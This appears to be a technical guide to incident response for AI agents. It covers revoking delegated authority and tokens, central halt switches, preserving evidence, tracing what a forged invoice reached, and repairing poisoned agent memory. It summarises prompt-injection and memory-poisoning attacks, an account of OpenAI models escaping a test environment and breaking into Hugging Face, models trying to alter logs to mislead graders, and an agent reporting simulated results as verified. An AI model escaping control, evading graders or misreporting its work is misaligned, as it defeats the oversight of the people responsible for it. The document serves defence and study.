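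Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose authority. They treat delegations as arrows in a graph G that starts from trusted sources. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a path of valid delegations connects to a source. Withdrawing delegation e should then cut off

reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

meaning the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. Software can compute this by searching the graph twice. When staff withdraw several delegations at once, it must remove them all before the second search. Otherwise, if the claims agent and the complaints agent both withdraw their permission, each separate calculation finds that the second agent is still authorised by the other route, and nobody cuts it off.

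The three researchers replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a common agent framework. In 320 cases, a simple cascade would have cut off a shared agent that had another valid source of authority. Their method avoided this in all 320. The 500 runs cover only 25 combinations of workflow and input, each repeated 20 times. Still, 13 of the 25 combinations contained shared agents, and 8 involved sharing across organisations.

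After a manipulation, though, this rule is too lenient by itself. The second agent would keep its access through the complaints agent while its memory still held the false bank account. A valid permission from elsewhere does not show that an agent is uncompromised, and *VERA* accepts that when a key is compromised, all of its holder's permissions should be revoked. The insurer should use the graph to identify which agents lose authority, and separately suspend any agent that took data from the claims agent. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority that a delegation confers from the part that an agent may use now. Staff could limit the second agent to reading but leave the delegation in place, so that they would not have to rebuild it if the agent turned out to be unaffected.

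Revoking one agent's access without stopping the others also requires each agent to have its own identity. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of agents, each with its own signed identity, attacked a gateway, a program that checks requests before passing them on. The gateway offered them a decoy credential. It revoked three agents' access when they first used the decoy and refused their 58 later requests, while the others kept access. If the agents had shared one API key, deleting it would have stopped all of them. In another run, the gateway revoked the access of a legitimate agent that had the correct key but chose the decoy, so automatic revocation must be reversible too.

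### What each delay costs

An organisation can estimate the harm from a slow response by adding up its delays. If a manipulated agent takes r harmful actions an hour, the expected number of harmful actions is

N = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_revoke),

where the three delays, in hours, are the time to detect the problem, to decide on a response and to make the revocation effective. For the claims agent, r is 2.4 payments an hour, which costs one euro a second. Detection took two and a half hours and accounts for the six false payments. Ten minutes of deliberation adds an expected 0.4 payments, or 600 euros.

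If staff then only block renewal and let a new 60-minute access token expire, the insurer can expect to lose 2.4 more payments, or 3,600 euros. With a 5-minute token, the expected loss is 0.2 payments, or 300 euros. These figures assume the agent received the token just before the decision. If the decision comes at a random point in the token's lifetime, half the lifetime remains on average, so the expected losses halve.

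Shorter-lived tokens save 3,300 euros in this example, but detecting the fraud after 15 minutes instead of 150 would have saved 8,100. At the agent's maximum rate of payment, waiting for the 60-minute token to expire could cost 32,000 euros. The formula is less useful for data theft, because one successful request may do most of the damage.

Revoking an agent's access takes as long as the slowest route takes to close. A token that expires after 5 minutes does little good if a service uses it to open a session that lasts a day.

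### Waiting for expiry or revoking actively

An organisation can rely on credentials with short lifetimes, actively tell services that a credential is no longer valid, or do both. Active revocation is hard because many access tokens carry a digital signature that services verify without contacting the issuer. OAuth has a standard request for revoking a token, but it goes to the authorization server, so a service that checks only the signature will keep accepting the token until it expires. Shared signals address this by notifying services when a session or credential ends. With a status list, the issuer publishes the current status of many tokens in one compact file, which services download at intervals.

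| Method | How long the old credential may work | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | Until it expires | The agent cannot renew it and stops |
| Query to the issuer at each request | Seconds, plus any caching | The service must refuse requests or accept tokens unchecked |
| Shared signals | Until the service applies the notice | The service may keep accepting the token, and nobody may notice |
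| Status list | Until the next download | The service must decide how old a copy it will use |

A service that cannot reach the issuer or a current revocation list must either accept tokens unchecked (fail open) or refuse them all (fail closed). If it fails open, anyone who can block the connection can keep a revoked credential working. If it fails closed, a fault in one server causes an outage for every agent, and an attacker can trigger that outage deliberately. The choice should depend on the action. The insurer could refuse payments whenever its list is more than a minute old, since delaying a repair does less harm than sending money to a stranger, but allow claim files to be read for another fifteen minutes.

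Short-lived tokens avoid this dilemma for the service but make agents depend on the authorization server that issues them. An agent needs 24 tokens a day if each lasts 60 minutes, and 288 if each lasts 5 minutes. If the server fails for ten minutes, every agent with 5-minute tokens stops. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes heartbeat-bound credentials, which apply the same idea to chains of agents. A parent agent must prove at regular intervals that it is still active, and when the proofs stop, the credentials of the agents below it expire. This works even if nobody can contact those agents, but if the parent crashes, healthy agents below it also stop.

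Combining the methods is usually best for agents that can do serious harm. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes short-lived tokens tied to a key in secure hardware, along with shared signals that cause the agent's keys to be destroyed when the organisation's login service revokes access. Tying a token to a key makes a stolen copy useless without the key, but it gives no protection against a manipulated agent, which has the key. The insurer would therefore depend on the short lifetime and the signals.

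A revocation notice may have no effect even when it is received. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up eight gateways that checked agents' tool calls and two receivers that each passed revocation notices to four of the gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a notice, but the researchers had blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. Those four gateways kept accepting the revoked authority, and 112 of 225 calls took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second installation. The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the gateways they cut off, so the proportion does not estimate how often revocation fails. They also ran an agent that could freely choose its next step. The gateways refused all 31 calls it made after the revocation when delivery was normal, but allowed 344 calls when the connection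 was blocked, and those calls made 145 changes to files or databases.

The sender cannot tell from the acknowledgements whether every gateway has applied the revocation, because the messages look the same when one has not. The researchers therefore require a confirmation from each gateway and a separate check, over a set period, that no forbidden action has taken effect. These measures cover only the gateways on the list. If the insurer has forgotten a service that accepts the claims agent's token, the revocation will look complete when it is not.

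### OpenAI's central halt system

OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, stops a model's output instead of revoking credentials at each service. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job gets an identifier and sends it with every request to an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine checks with Control Room before it produces output. Once a person or monitoring system orders a halt, the engines refuse that job's requests. OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers change the code of individual jobs all the time, while all jobs share a few routes to the models.

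The halt takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. There is a delay because the engines handle so many requests that they cache and reuse recent authorisations, which makes a cached authorisation much like a very short-lived token. At the insurer's rate of loss, 35 seconds would cost 35 euros. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that OpenAI continually searches for engines running without the check, which addresses the problem of the forgotten gateway.

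The 35 seconds do not include detection or the decision, and an incident in September shows how long a decision can take. A model in training reached the internet through a gap in its restrictions. Nobody had manipulated it, but the same kinds of delay can follow a manipulation. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which led to confusion about whether it should stop at all. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. At the insurer, a delay of that length would cost another 9,000 euros, so a faster switch helps little unless someone knows when to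 use it and has the authority to do so.

Halting the model also leaves other work running. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may continue after it loses access to the model. A halted claims agent could not choose a new payment, but a payment order already in the queue would still go out, and an outsider who had copied the agent's token could still use that token. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise treats OpenAI's safeguards as layers, so that others can limit the harm when one fails. A company that rents its model cannot change the vendor's engines, but it can route its agents' model requests through its own gateway and stop them there.

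### Salesloft Drift and the scope of revocation

In August 2025 intruders used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot that Salesloft provides for business websites. The tokens connected Drift to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The intruders held the tokens themselves, so switching off the chatbot would not have stopped them. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* traces the theft to an intrusion into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025.

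The data theft began as early as 8 August and lasted until at least 18 August, according to Google findings reported by Krebs on Security (2025). On 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and said it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*. The announcement did not mention the token theft, which Google made public in a warning on 26 August. The theft affected up to 700 customers, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*. Revocation came twelve days after the first known theft and two days after the last, so most of the harm came from slow detection. Shorter-lived access tokens would not have solved the problem, because the attackers also had refresh tokens, as Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens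 Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* notes.

The first revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft initially said customers who did not use the Salesforce connection were unaffected. But on 9 August the attackers had used stolen tokens to read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift, according to Wiz, a cloud security company. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. Wiz relays the advice to replace all credentials for every application connected to Drift. Responders who suspect one stolen token should start from a list of everything its holder could reach rather than from the first service to report a theft.

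### Cline and the test of the old credential

By contrast, Cline, which makes a coding agent, knew which credentials to replace but missed one. It had used an AI agent to sort problem reports that anyone could submit. The agent was vulnerable to prompt injection, and this exposed the credentials Cline used to publish its software. A security researcher reported the vulnerability on 1 January 2026, but Cline acted only when he made it public on 9 February. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) says that staff removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials.

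Cline replaced two of the publishing tokens correctly. For npm, a public registry of software packages, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. When the team checked npm's management page, it showed no active tokens because it did not display the exposed one. Eight days later, on 17 February, an outsider used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token about eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) gives the same eight-hour window and reports no malicious behaviour in the package.

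Cline now requires staff to test the actual credential after replacing it, instead of relying on a management page. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Its build service now proves its identity to npm for each release, so there is no stored publishing token for staff to overlook next time.

A test of the old credential would have exposed the mistake on 9 February. For the claims agent, staff should record each credential's fingerprint, a short value computed from the credential that identifies it without revealing it, before revoking the credential. They should also keep a protected copy of the credential for testing and destroy it afterwards unless investigators need it. They then use this copy from outside the agent to send each service a harmless request, such as asking for the account name. A refusal counts only if the same request works with a valid credential, since the service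 might be down. Staff should also try to obtain a new access token with the old refresh token, and repeat all the tests once the longest cache time has passed.

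## Preserving evidence and tracing what the manipulation reached

Revoking the claims agent's credentials stops it from acting, but the insurer still has to find out what misled it and where the false information went. Containing and restoring the agent can destroy the records that show this. Closing a session may discard the text the model was processing, cancelling a queued job may delete its details, and restoring the agent's memory overwrites the false entry. Staff therefore have to start saving evidence during containment, copying each record before they change it.

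### What to capture

According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the trace of an agent's run may include instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, messages between agents and final answers. After a manipulation, responders also need the agent's configuration, the model version and the logs of the services the agent acted on.

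| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What may change or destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text given to the model at each step | What the agent had read when it acted | The session ends, or the scaffolding shortens the text |
| Documents and web pages as retrieved | What came from outside | The sender edits or deletes the original |
| Tool calls, results and refusals | What the agent did and tried to do | The log reaches its storage limit |
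| Memory, with the time and source of each entry | Which false facts persist, and since when | The agent overwrites entries, or staff restore a backup |
| Instructions, permissions and tool settings | What the agent could do at the time | Containment changes them |
| Model version and settings | Which model to use in a replay | The vendor updates the model |
| Logs of the bank, mailbox and other services | What took effect | The service deletes old records |

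Many systems save only the user's request and the agent's answer. At the insurer, that would leave out the memory entry that supplied the false account, because the scaffolding added it to the model's input. Logged refusals can show that the agent is still acting on the false information, for example if it tries to pay the false account at 11:45 and the check blocks the payment. They are easy to overlook because the blocked actions did no harm.

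### Saving evidence without prolonging the harm

If staff copy the agent's memory before suspending payments, false payments continue while they copy. Shutting the agent down immediately stops them sooner but may erase session text that exists nowhere else.

Authorization-scoped containment avoids most of this conflict. The check that refuses payments is outside the agent, so using it leaves the agent's memory and session intact. Staff can suspend payments first, then save the evidence, and only then cancel jobs or restore anything. Staff should not wait long to revoke credentials, but revoking them can close sessions and may lock investigators out of records they could reach only through the agent's account. If the agent can still do serious harm by a route that bypasses the check, staff should stop the agent and accept the loss of evidence.

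A snapshot, which is a copy of a system's state at a single moment, shortens the delay. Staff should pause the agent between steps before taking the snapshot, so that the memory and the log match. They should also export the list of queued jobs before cancelling any. The snapshot contains the attacker's text and perhaps working credentials, so nobody should start the copy with access to live services.

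External logs reduce the conflict further. If the scaffolding sends every tool call to a separate system as it happens, most of the evidence is already saved when someone detects the manipulation. The agent must not be able to write to that system, and any tampering with the records should ideally be detectable.

### Records from the Hugging Face intrusion

An intrusion in July 2026 showed how useful such records can be. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, some of the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had manipulated the models, but investigators still had to reconstruct what many agents had done.

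Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used analysis agents on more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real effects from decoys. By the company's estimate, this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own hardware, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. Other organisations would do well to choose such a model in advance and to give it no tools that act on live systems, because it will read text written by an attacker.

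Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of a second account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's logs from an outside machine that the agent had used as a base. It matched these with its own platform logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. That number covers only the actions it could recover, and few victims will obtain an attacker's logs. The insurer is in a better position because the manipulated agent is its own.

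Preserved files also connected the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had saved from an outside account that its agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account. Four days earlier, Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the intrusion. The insurer could likewise use the false account number to match its records with the bank's.

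Saved evidence helps only if someone understands it in time. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But the incident response leaders did not yet realise how the agents had been using the service to communicate with one another. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the intrusion began the next day.

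OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to mislead automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. This is some evidence for keeping logs out of an agent's reach, although OpenAI may have missed other attempts.

### Searching backward and forward

The usual method of tracing an intrusion through logs comes from BackTracker, a program Samuel King and Peter Chen presented in 2003. BackTracker recorded how the files and running programs on a computer affected one another. Starting from a sign of intrusion, such as an altered file, it worked backward to find how the intruder had got in. In *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, King, Mao and colleagues added a forward search for everything the intrusion had affected and extended both searches across several computers.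 In a test with a computer worm on four web servers, they started from an alert on one server, traced the worm back to the server it had entered first, and then searched forward to find the other two infected machines.

For an agent, the graph's nodes are documents, sessions, memory entries and outside actions such as payments. An arrow u → v at time t means that information passed from u to v at t. Reading creates an arrow from the document to the session, and writing creates one from the session to whatever it wrote. Each marked item x also has a time T(x).

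The backward search works as follows:

1. Mark the harmful action h and set T(h) to the time it happened.
2. Go through the log from the latest event to the earliest.
3. For each arrow u → v at time t, if v is marked and t ≤ T(v), mark u. If u was not already marked, set T(u) = t.
4. At the end, examine the marked items that have no incoming arrows. These are the possible entry points.

The time condition excludes anything that came too late to have had an effect. For example, a document that a session read at 10:00 can't have influenced a payment the session made at 09:30.

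The forward search starts at the entry point and reads the log from the earliest event to the latest. For each arrow u → v at time t, it marks v if u is marked and t ≥ T(u). When it marks v for the first time, it sets T(v) = t. Each search needs one pass through the log.

### Following the forged invoice

Suppose the claims agent handles each invoice and each payment in a separate session, and the relevant part of its log looks like this:

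| Time | Event | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A session reads the forged invoice and stores the false account | Invoice → session → memory entry |
| 09:20 | A session reads the entry and makes the first false payment | Memory entry → session → payment |
| 09:45 to 11:00 | Four more sessions do the same | As above, four times |
| 10:20 | The second agent copies the entry | Memory entry → copy |
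| 11:25 | A session reads the entry and makes the sixth false payment | Memory entry → session → payment |

Staff start the backward search at the sixth payment. It leads to the session that made the payment, then to the memory entry, the 09:00 session and the forged invoice. It also marks everything else these sessions read, such as the claim file and the operator's instructions, and staff have to examine those too. King and Chen suggested shortening this work by running the search from several signs of intrusion and keeping only what the results have in common. The six false payments concern different claims, but all six searches lead to the same memory entry and the same invoice.

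The forward search from the invoice finds the memory entry, the six payments and the second agent's copy. The backward search could not have found the copy, because the copy contributed to none of the payments. Staff then trace what the second agent has done with the copy since 10:20. They should start the forward search at the invoice rather than the memory entry, because the 09:00 session may have done something else after reading the invoice, such as sending an email.

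### Over-tracing

The result depends heavily on what counts as one item in the graph. If the claims agent did all its work in one long session, every action after 09:00 would count as following from the invoice. The forward search would mark all 40 payments and as many as 13 memory entries, though only 6 payments and 1 entry are false. King and colleagues describe the same problem in network services, where a program that handles many requests in one process appears to depend on every request it has received. Starting a new process for each request keeps the requests apart, just as separate sessions keep an agent's tasks apart.

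Files that many programs share also make unrelated events look connected. BackTracker therefore ignored some of them, such as the record of logins, which makes each login appear to depend on all earlier ones. King and Chen tried this on a computer deliberately left open to attack. One day's log contained 155,344 objects. The backward search reduced these to 5,281, and filtering left 24, few enough for a person to examine. But a filter can remove a link the attacker used, so investigators should record what they filtered out and put it back if the trace leads nowhere.

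The insurer can filter payments more precisely by the false account number than by the graph. If the scaffolding inserts all 13 memory entries into every session, the graph marks all 40 payments, but only 6 contain that number. Staff should still check the amounts and recipients of the other 34, because the invoice may have changed something besides the account.

### Missing links

Tracing too much takes up staff time, but missing a link is more dangerous because staff can't tell from the graph that it's missing. The second agent may have copied the false entry from a shared database that keeps no log of reads, or an employee may have pasted the account number into an email. King and colleagues could follow an intrusion only across machines they administered, and the insurer likewise can't see into the bank's or the model vendor's systems. Staff should therefore also search every system they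 can reach for the false account number, whether or not an arrow in the graph leads there.

Agents' logs often omit the link between a stored memory and the harmful action it causes. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (June 2026), Jun Wen Leong examined attacks in which an agent stores a malicious rule in its memory, and the rule later causes it to send data to an outsider. When the agent could get the rule only by calling a memory tool, the log showed a memory read before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks. When the scaffolding automatically inserted the rule into the model's input, attacks still succeeded, but the agent's tool log showed no such read. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, the read appeared in all 80 successful attacks that relied on the memory tool and in none of the 141 that relied on automatic insertion.

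As Leong points out, a log of the agent's own tool calls omits memory reads by design, because the scaffolding performs them. The scaffolding should therefore record a separate event for each memory entry it inserts, which existing logging standards allow.

The recorded link makes a poor alarm, because an agent that looks up an address and sends an honest email leaves the same sequence of events as an attack. In tests with 13 models, a detector that flagged this sequence had false-positive rates of 24.7 to 57.6 percent. If one session in a hundred were an attack, at most 3.85 percent of the alarms would be genuine. Even with an added check on the recipient, the detector flagged 45 percent of legitimate external emails. Leong recommended the sequence as a first filter but withdrew the advice in a later revision. At the insurer, the detector would flag the correct payments along with the false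 ones. Staff can still use the recorded reads to work backward from a harm they already know about.

### Influence inside the model's context

Even a complete log can't show what happened between the text the model read and the action it chose. If a session read 13 memory entries, a claim file and an invoice before making a payment, the log shows that any of them could have influenced the payment, but not which ones did. The survey by Wang and colleagues also distinguishes influencing an action from supporting it, since a false memory entry can cause an action without giving a valid reason for it. Investigators need to know what the entry influenced to find the damage, but to decide whether a particular payment was right, they need to know whether there was a valid reason for it.

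Investigators can test for influence by changing one thing at a time. The insurer could replay a saved payment session with a simulated payment service, many times with the false entry and many times without it. If the agent pays the false account only when the entry is present, the entry is very probably the cause. The test requires the exact text and model version, which is a reason to save both.

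In an experiment of this kind, Leong always included the malicious rule in the text the model read and varied only the contents of the memory store. The agent retrieved the rule from memory in all 108 trials where the store contained it and in none of the 108 where it did not. Because the agent had already been reading the rule when it retrieved it, an investigator who found the logged read might wrongly conclude that the rule had first reached the agent from memory.

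*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) labels each link in a failure as observed, supported by an intervention, or hypothesised. The insurer could label the links in its own graph the same way, so that nobody later mistakes a guess for a finding.

If staff ask the agent why it paid the account, they should check its answer against the logs, because the model composes that answer from the same text that misled it. The claims agent would probably reply that the account was on file for the garage, which is true but doesn't reveal the forgery. Agents also report work they haven't done. In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent acknowledged that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. But an agent's answer may lead staff to a document they have not yet examined. They should question an isolated copy, since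 each question adds to the session and the agent may store its answer in memory.

### Where errors began in 95 failed runs

The gyms come from a study by Wang and colleagues, published in November 2026, of 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents, mainly on question-answering and programming tasks. None of the runs involved an attack or harmed an outside system. A language model, Claude, read each run and annotated where the error began, what contradicted it and what might have stopped it. The study did not measure how far human annotators would agree, but it compared 88 of the runs with earlier human labels of the decisive mistake. In 52 of them, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the label.

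In those 88 runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the origin and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 37 runs, Claude placed the origin before the step that people had labelled decisive, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the error. So an investigator who reads only the last few steps before the harm will often miss the cause, and a log that keeps only recent steps may no longer contain it.

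In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, although it was in the text they had read, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. When agents responded to a problem, they usually retried or changed the plan, and no response removed the error completely. The insurer's staff should therefore look for contradictions in what the agent had already read, such as an older invoice from the same garage with a different account number.

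The study also shows how investigators can blame the wrong component. In 26 of 58 runs in one collection, a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the scaffolding then issued a final answer that no agent had written, and in 21 of the 25, human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a simple text search, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. The evidence to capture therefore includes the scaffolding's error messages.

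Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, and the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread to state that the agent shared with others. Claude judged this from the logs, and nobody reran the agents to test it. The proportions may also differ after attacks, where the fault often comes from a document or memory entry that responders can identify and remove. In the insurer's case, the fault was traced to a memory entry that a restore can remove, and to a copy that would remain after restoring the claims agent.

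## Restoring the agent's memory, instructions and configuration

The insurer's staff now know that the forged invoice left one false entry in the claims agent's memory and that the second agent holds a copy. They also have a snapshot of the memory from 11:30. The repair has to remove the false entry and keep as much of the rest as possible. Recovering the 9,000 euros already sent is a separate job. Until the repair is finished, neither agent should write to its memory or read the other's, because the second agent could pass the false entry back to the first.

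### Four ways to repair a memory

In a full rollback, staff pick a backup from before the manipulation, check it and replace the agent's whole memory with it, discarding whatever the agent has stored since. For the insurer, this means loading the 08:00 backup and losing the 12 valid entries.

Deletion by source removes only what came from one source. Staff identify the source, list the entries that came from it, delete them and anything derived from them, and rebuild the search index. At the insurer, this removes one entry and keeps the other 12. The method depends on each entry recording its source. The second agent's copy may name the claims agent as its source instead of the invoice, in which case a search for the invoice alone would miss it.

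If nobody knows the source, software can rank the entries by how suspicious they look. Staff then remove the highest-ranked entries and rerun the task that went wrong, repeating both steps until the harm stops.

Rebuilding from verified originals is the only method in which staff check whether the memory entries are true. They start with an empty memory and enter each fact again from a document or register that the agent could not alter. For a garage's bank account, they might use the signed contract or call a phone number the insurer already had.

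| Repair | What it requires | Result at the insurer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollback | A clean backup and a known starting time | False entry and 12 valid ones gone | Lost work, or a backup that is already corrupt |
| Deletion by source | A recorded source for every entry | False entry gone, 12 valid ones kept | Copies with a different recorded source |
| Ranking and removal | Replays of the harmful task | Probably the same, after some testing | Valid entries removed, false ones missed |
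| Rebuilding | Trustworthy originals and staff time | 12 entries checked and entered again | Slow, and impossible without originals |

The insurer can combine these methods by loading the 08:00 backup, taking the 12 other entries from the 11:30 snapshot, and checking each against its original before adding it. At five minutes an entry, the checks take an hour. Checking 10,000 entries would take more than 800 hours, so an organisation whose agent has a large memory would have to check only the entries that can affect payments or other serious actions.

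None of these repairs helps if the fault lies in the plan or the task description, as it often did in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run on the user's own computer and keep their memory, instructions and configuration in ordinary files. Such an agent needs to change some of these files to do its job, so a manipulated agent can corrupt those files using permissions it legitimately holds. The researchers built a lightweight version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and tested how well Linux could prevent, detect and reverse the corruption.

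In the recovery tests, the researchers backed up the agent's files, made one legitimate change, corrupted the files and then restored them. They kept the backup either under the agent's own account or in a protected location, a separate account that the agent could not write to. Both backups worked after ordinary corruption, but only the protected one survived when the attack also destroyed every backup within the agent's reach. In a further test, protected backups restored the files after all eight attacks, which damaged different kinds of files in different ways. The restored files matched the originals byte for byte, and the agent worked again. Eight attacks is a small sample, but the result doesn't depend much on sample size because it follows from access rights. The insurer should keep its backups under an account that the claims agent's credentials cannot open.

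Every restore also erased the legitimate change made after the backup. The test was designed to cause this loss, so the researchers measured normal losses separately in 236 runs without an attack. The median session changed one memory, instruction or configuration file. The average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 files per session depending on the kind of work, so going back one session erases many more changes for some agents than for others.

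The researchers tested five ways of protecting the main memory file against six ways of altering it. Making the file read-only stopped three of the six when the agent owned the file and four when an administrator owned it. In both cases the agent could still delete or replace the file through its folder. Linux's immutable flag and two access-control systems, AppArmor and Landlock, stopped all six but also blocked an update that the operator had approved. That makes them awkward for daily use but convenient during a repair, when only staff should change the memory.

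The detection tests used 55 attacks and 60 normal runs. Some detectors could judge only part of them.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | File changes between two snapshots | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Fixed rules about system activity | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
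| UNICORN | Graph of how programs and files affect one another | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistics, all work pooled | Size and timing of writes | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Statistics for each kind of work | Size and timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | Features of writes | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | Features of writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| FIGS, a sum of small trees | Features of writes | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

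The detectors that covered the most attacks also flagged many normal runs, and those with few false alarms could not classify more than half of the attacks. The researchers examined the system's records for 21 attacks and 21 matching normal runs. In all 42, the records identified the changed file and the agent as its writer, so such records show who changed a file and when, but not whether the change was malicious.

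### Choosing the recovery point

Chen, Denis and colleagues told the restore program which backup to use, and they leave open how anyone would choose one in practice. One way is to pick the backup with the lowest expected cost. For a backup taken at time s, this cost is roughly

c × n(s) + D × P(T ≤ s),

where n(s) is the number of valid entries stored after s, c is the cost of entering one again, T is the time the manipulation began, and D is the cost of restoring a memory that still contains false information.

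Suppose the insurer's staff estimate a 20 percent chance that another forged invoice left a false entry the day before. The 08:00 backup loses 12 valid entries, and an older backup that is certainly clean loses 52. Each lost entry costs 10 euros (c), and an hour of false payments costs 3,600 euros (D). The 08:00 backup then has an expected cost of 120 + 720 = 840 euros, against 520 euros for the older one. If more tracing reduced the chance to 10 percent, the expected cost of the 08:00 backup would fall to 480 euros, making it the better choice. It's therefore often worth spending another half hour on the logs before restoring anything.

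The recovery point also has to fit the systems that staff do not roll back. A memory from 08:00 contains none of the morning's payments, so if the claims agent relies on its memory to know which invoices it has paid, it might pay the 34 correct invoices again, at a cost of 51,000 euros. Staff should compare the restored memory with the payment records before the agent resumes work. Chen, Denis and colleagues did not test how to restore several parts of an agent's state to one consistent point.

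### Deleting by source

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common format for memory operations in which an entry can carry its source. One of the experiments tested seven repair procedures on a memory with 30 planted entries of five kinds. It scored each procedure by Recovery-Completeness (RC):

RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR.

ER measures how much of the planted material the repair removes, UR measures how much useful memory it keeps, and RR measures how well the repaired memory resists the return of what was removed. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which stays close to the lower of the two. The score is therefore zero for both doing nothing (ER is zero) and wiping the memory (UR is zero). A repair that removes all the planted material but keeps only 20 percent of the useful memory scores at most 0.33.

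Deleting every entry from an untrusted source did best, with an RC of 0.64. Content detectors from OWASP, a software security organisation, scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing. They look for leaked secrets and the typical wording of injected commands, but the planted entries were plausible statements, like the false bank account.

When an entry from a trusted source mixed true and false information, no automatic procedure removed the false part without also destroying the true part. At the insurer, such an entry could be a note with a garage's correct opening hours but the wrong account number. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets these entries aside for a person, who can rewrite them from the original documents.

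The result deserves some caution, because Munirathinam designed both the format and the benchmark and ran the test on a single memory store. Deletion by source will also do worse where entries have no recorded source or a wrong one. Another test in the same paper found that Cognee, one of the five memory systems Munirathinam connected to the format, does not give outside programs the identifier they need to delete a single record, so requests to delete one through memorywire have no effect. Staff should always check the store after a deletion to confirm that the entry is gone.

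### Ranking suspect entries

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of evidence to identify which memory entries are false. It replays each harmful event with one retrieved entry removed and measures how much the harm falls. It also compares entries on similar subjects and gives a higher score to those that contradict the others. The replays count for 60 percent of the combined score and the contradictions for 40 percent. It scores the whole memory before removing anything, so an early deletion cannot distort later scores.

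They tested it on two tasks, answering questions and shopping online, against MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary queries to plant entries in an agent's memory. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Task and model | Before the repair | After, with few planted entries | After, with about a quarter planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
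| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 10.0 | 70.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0.0 | 86.7 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |

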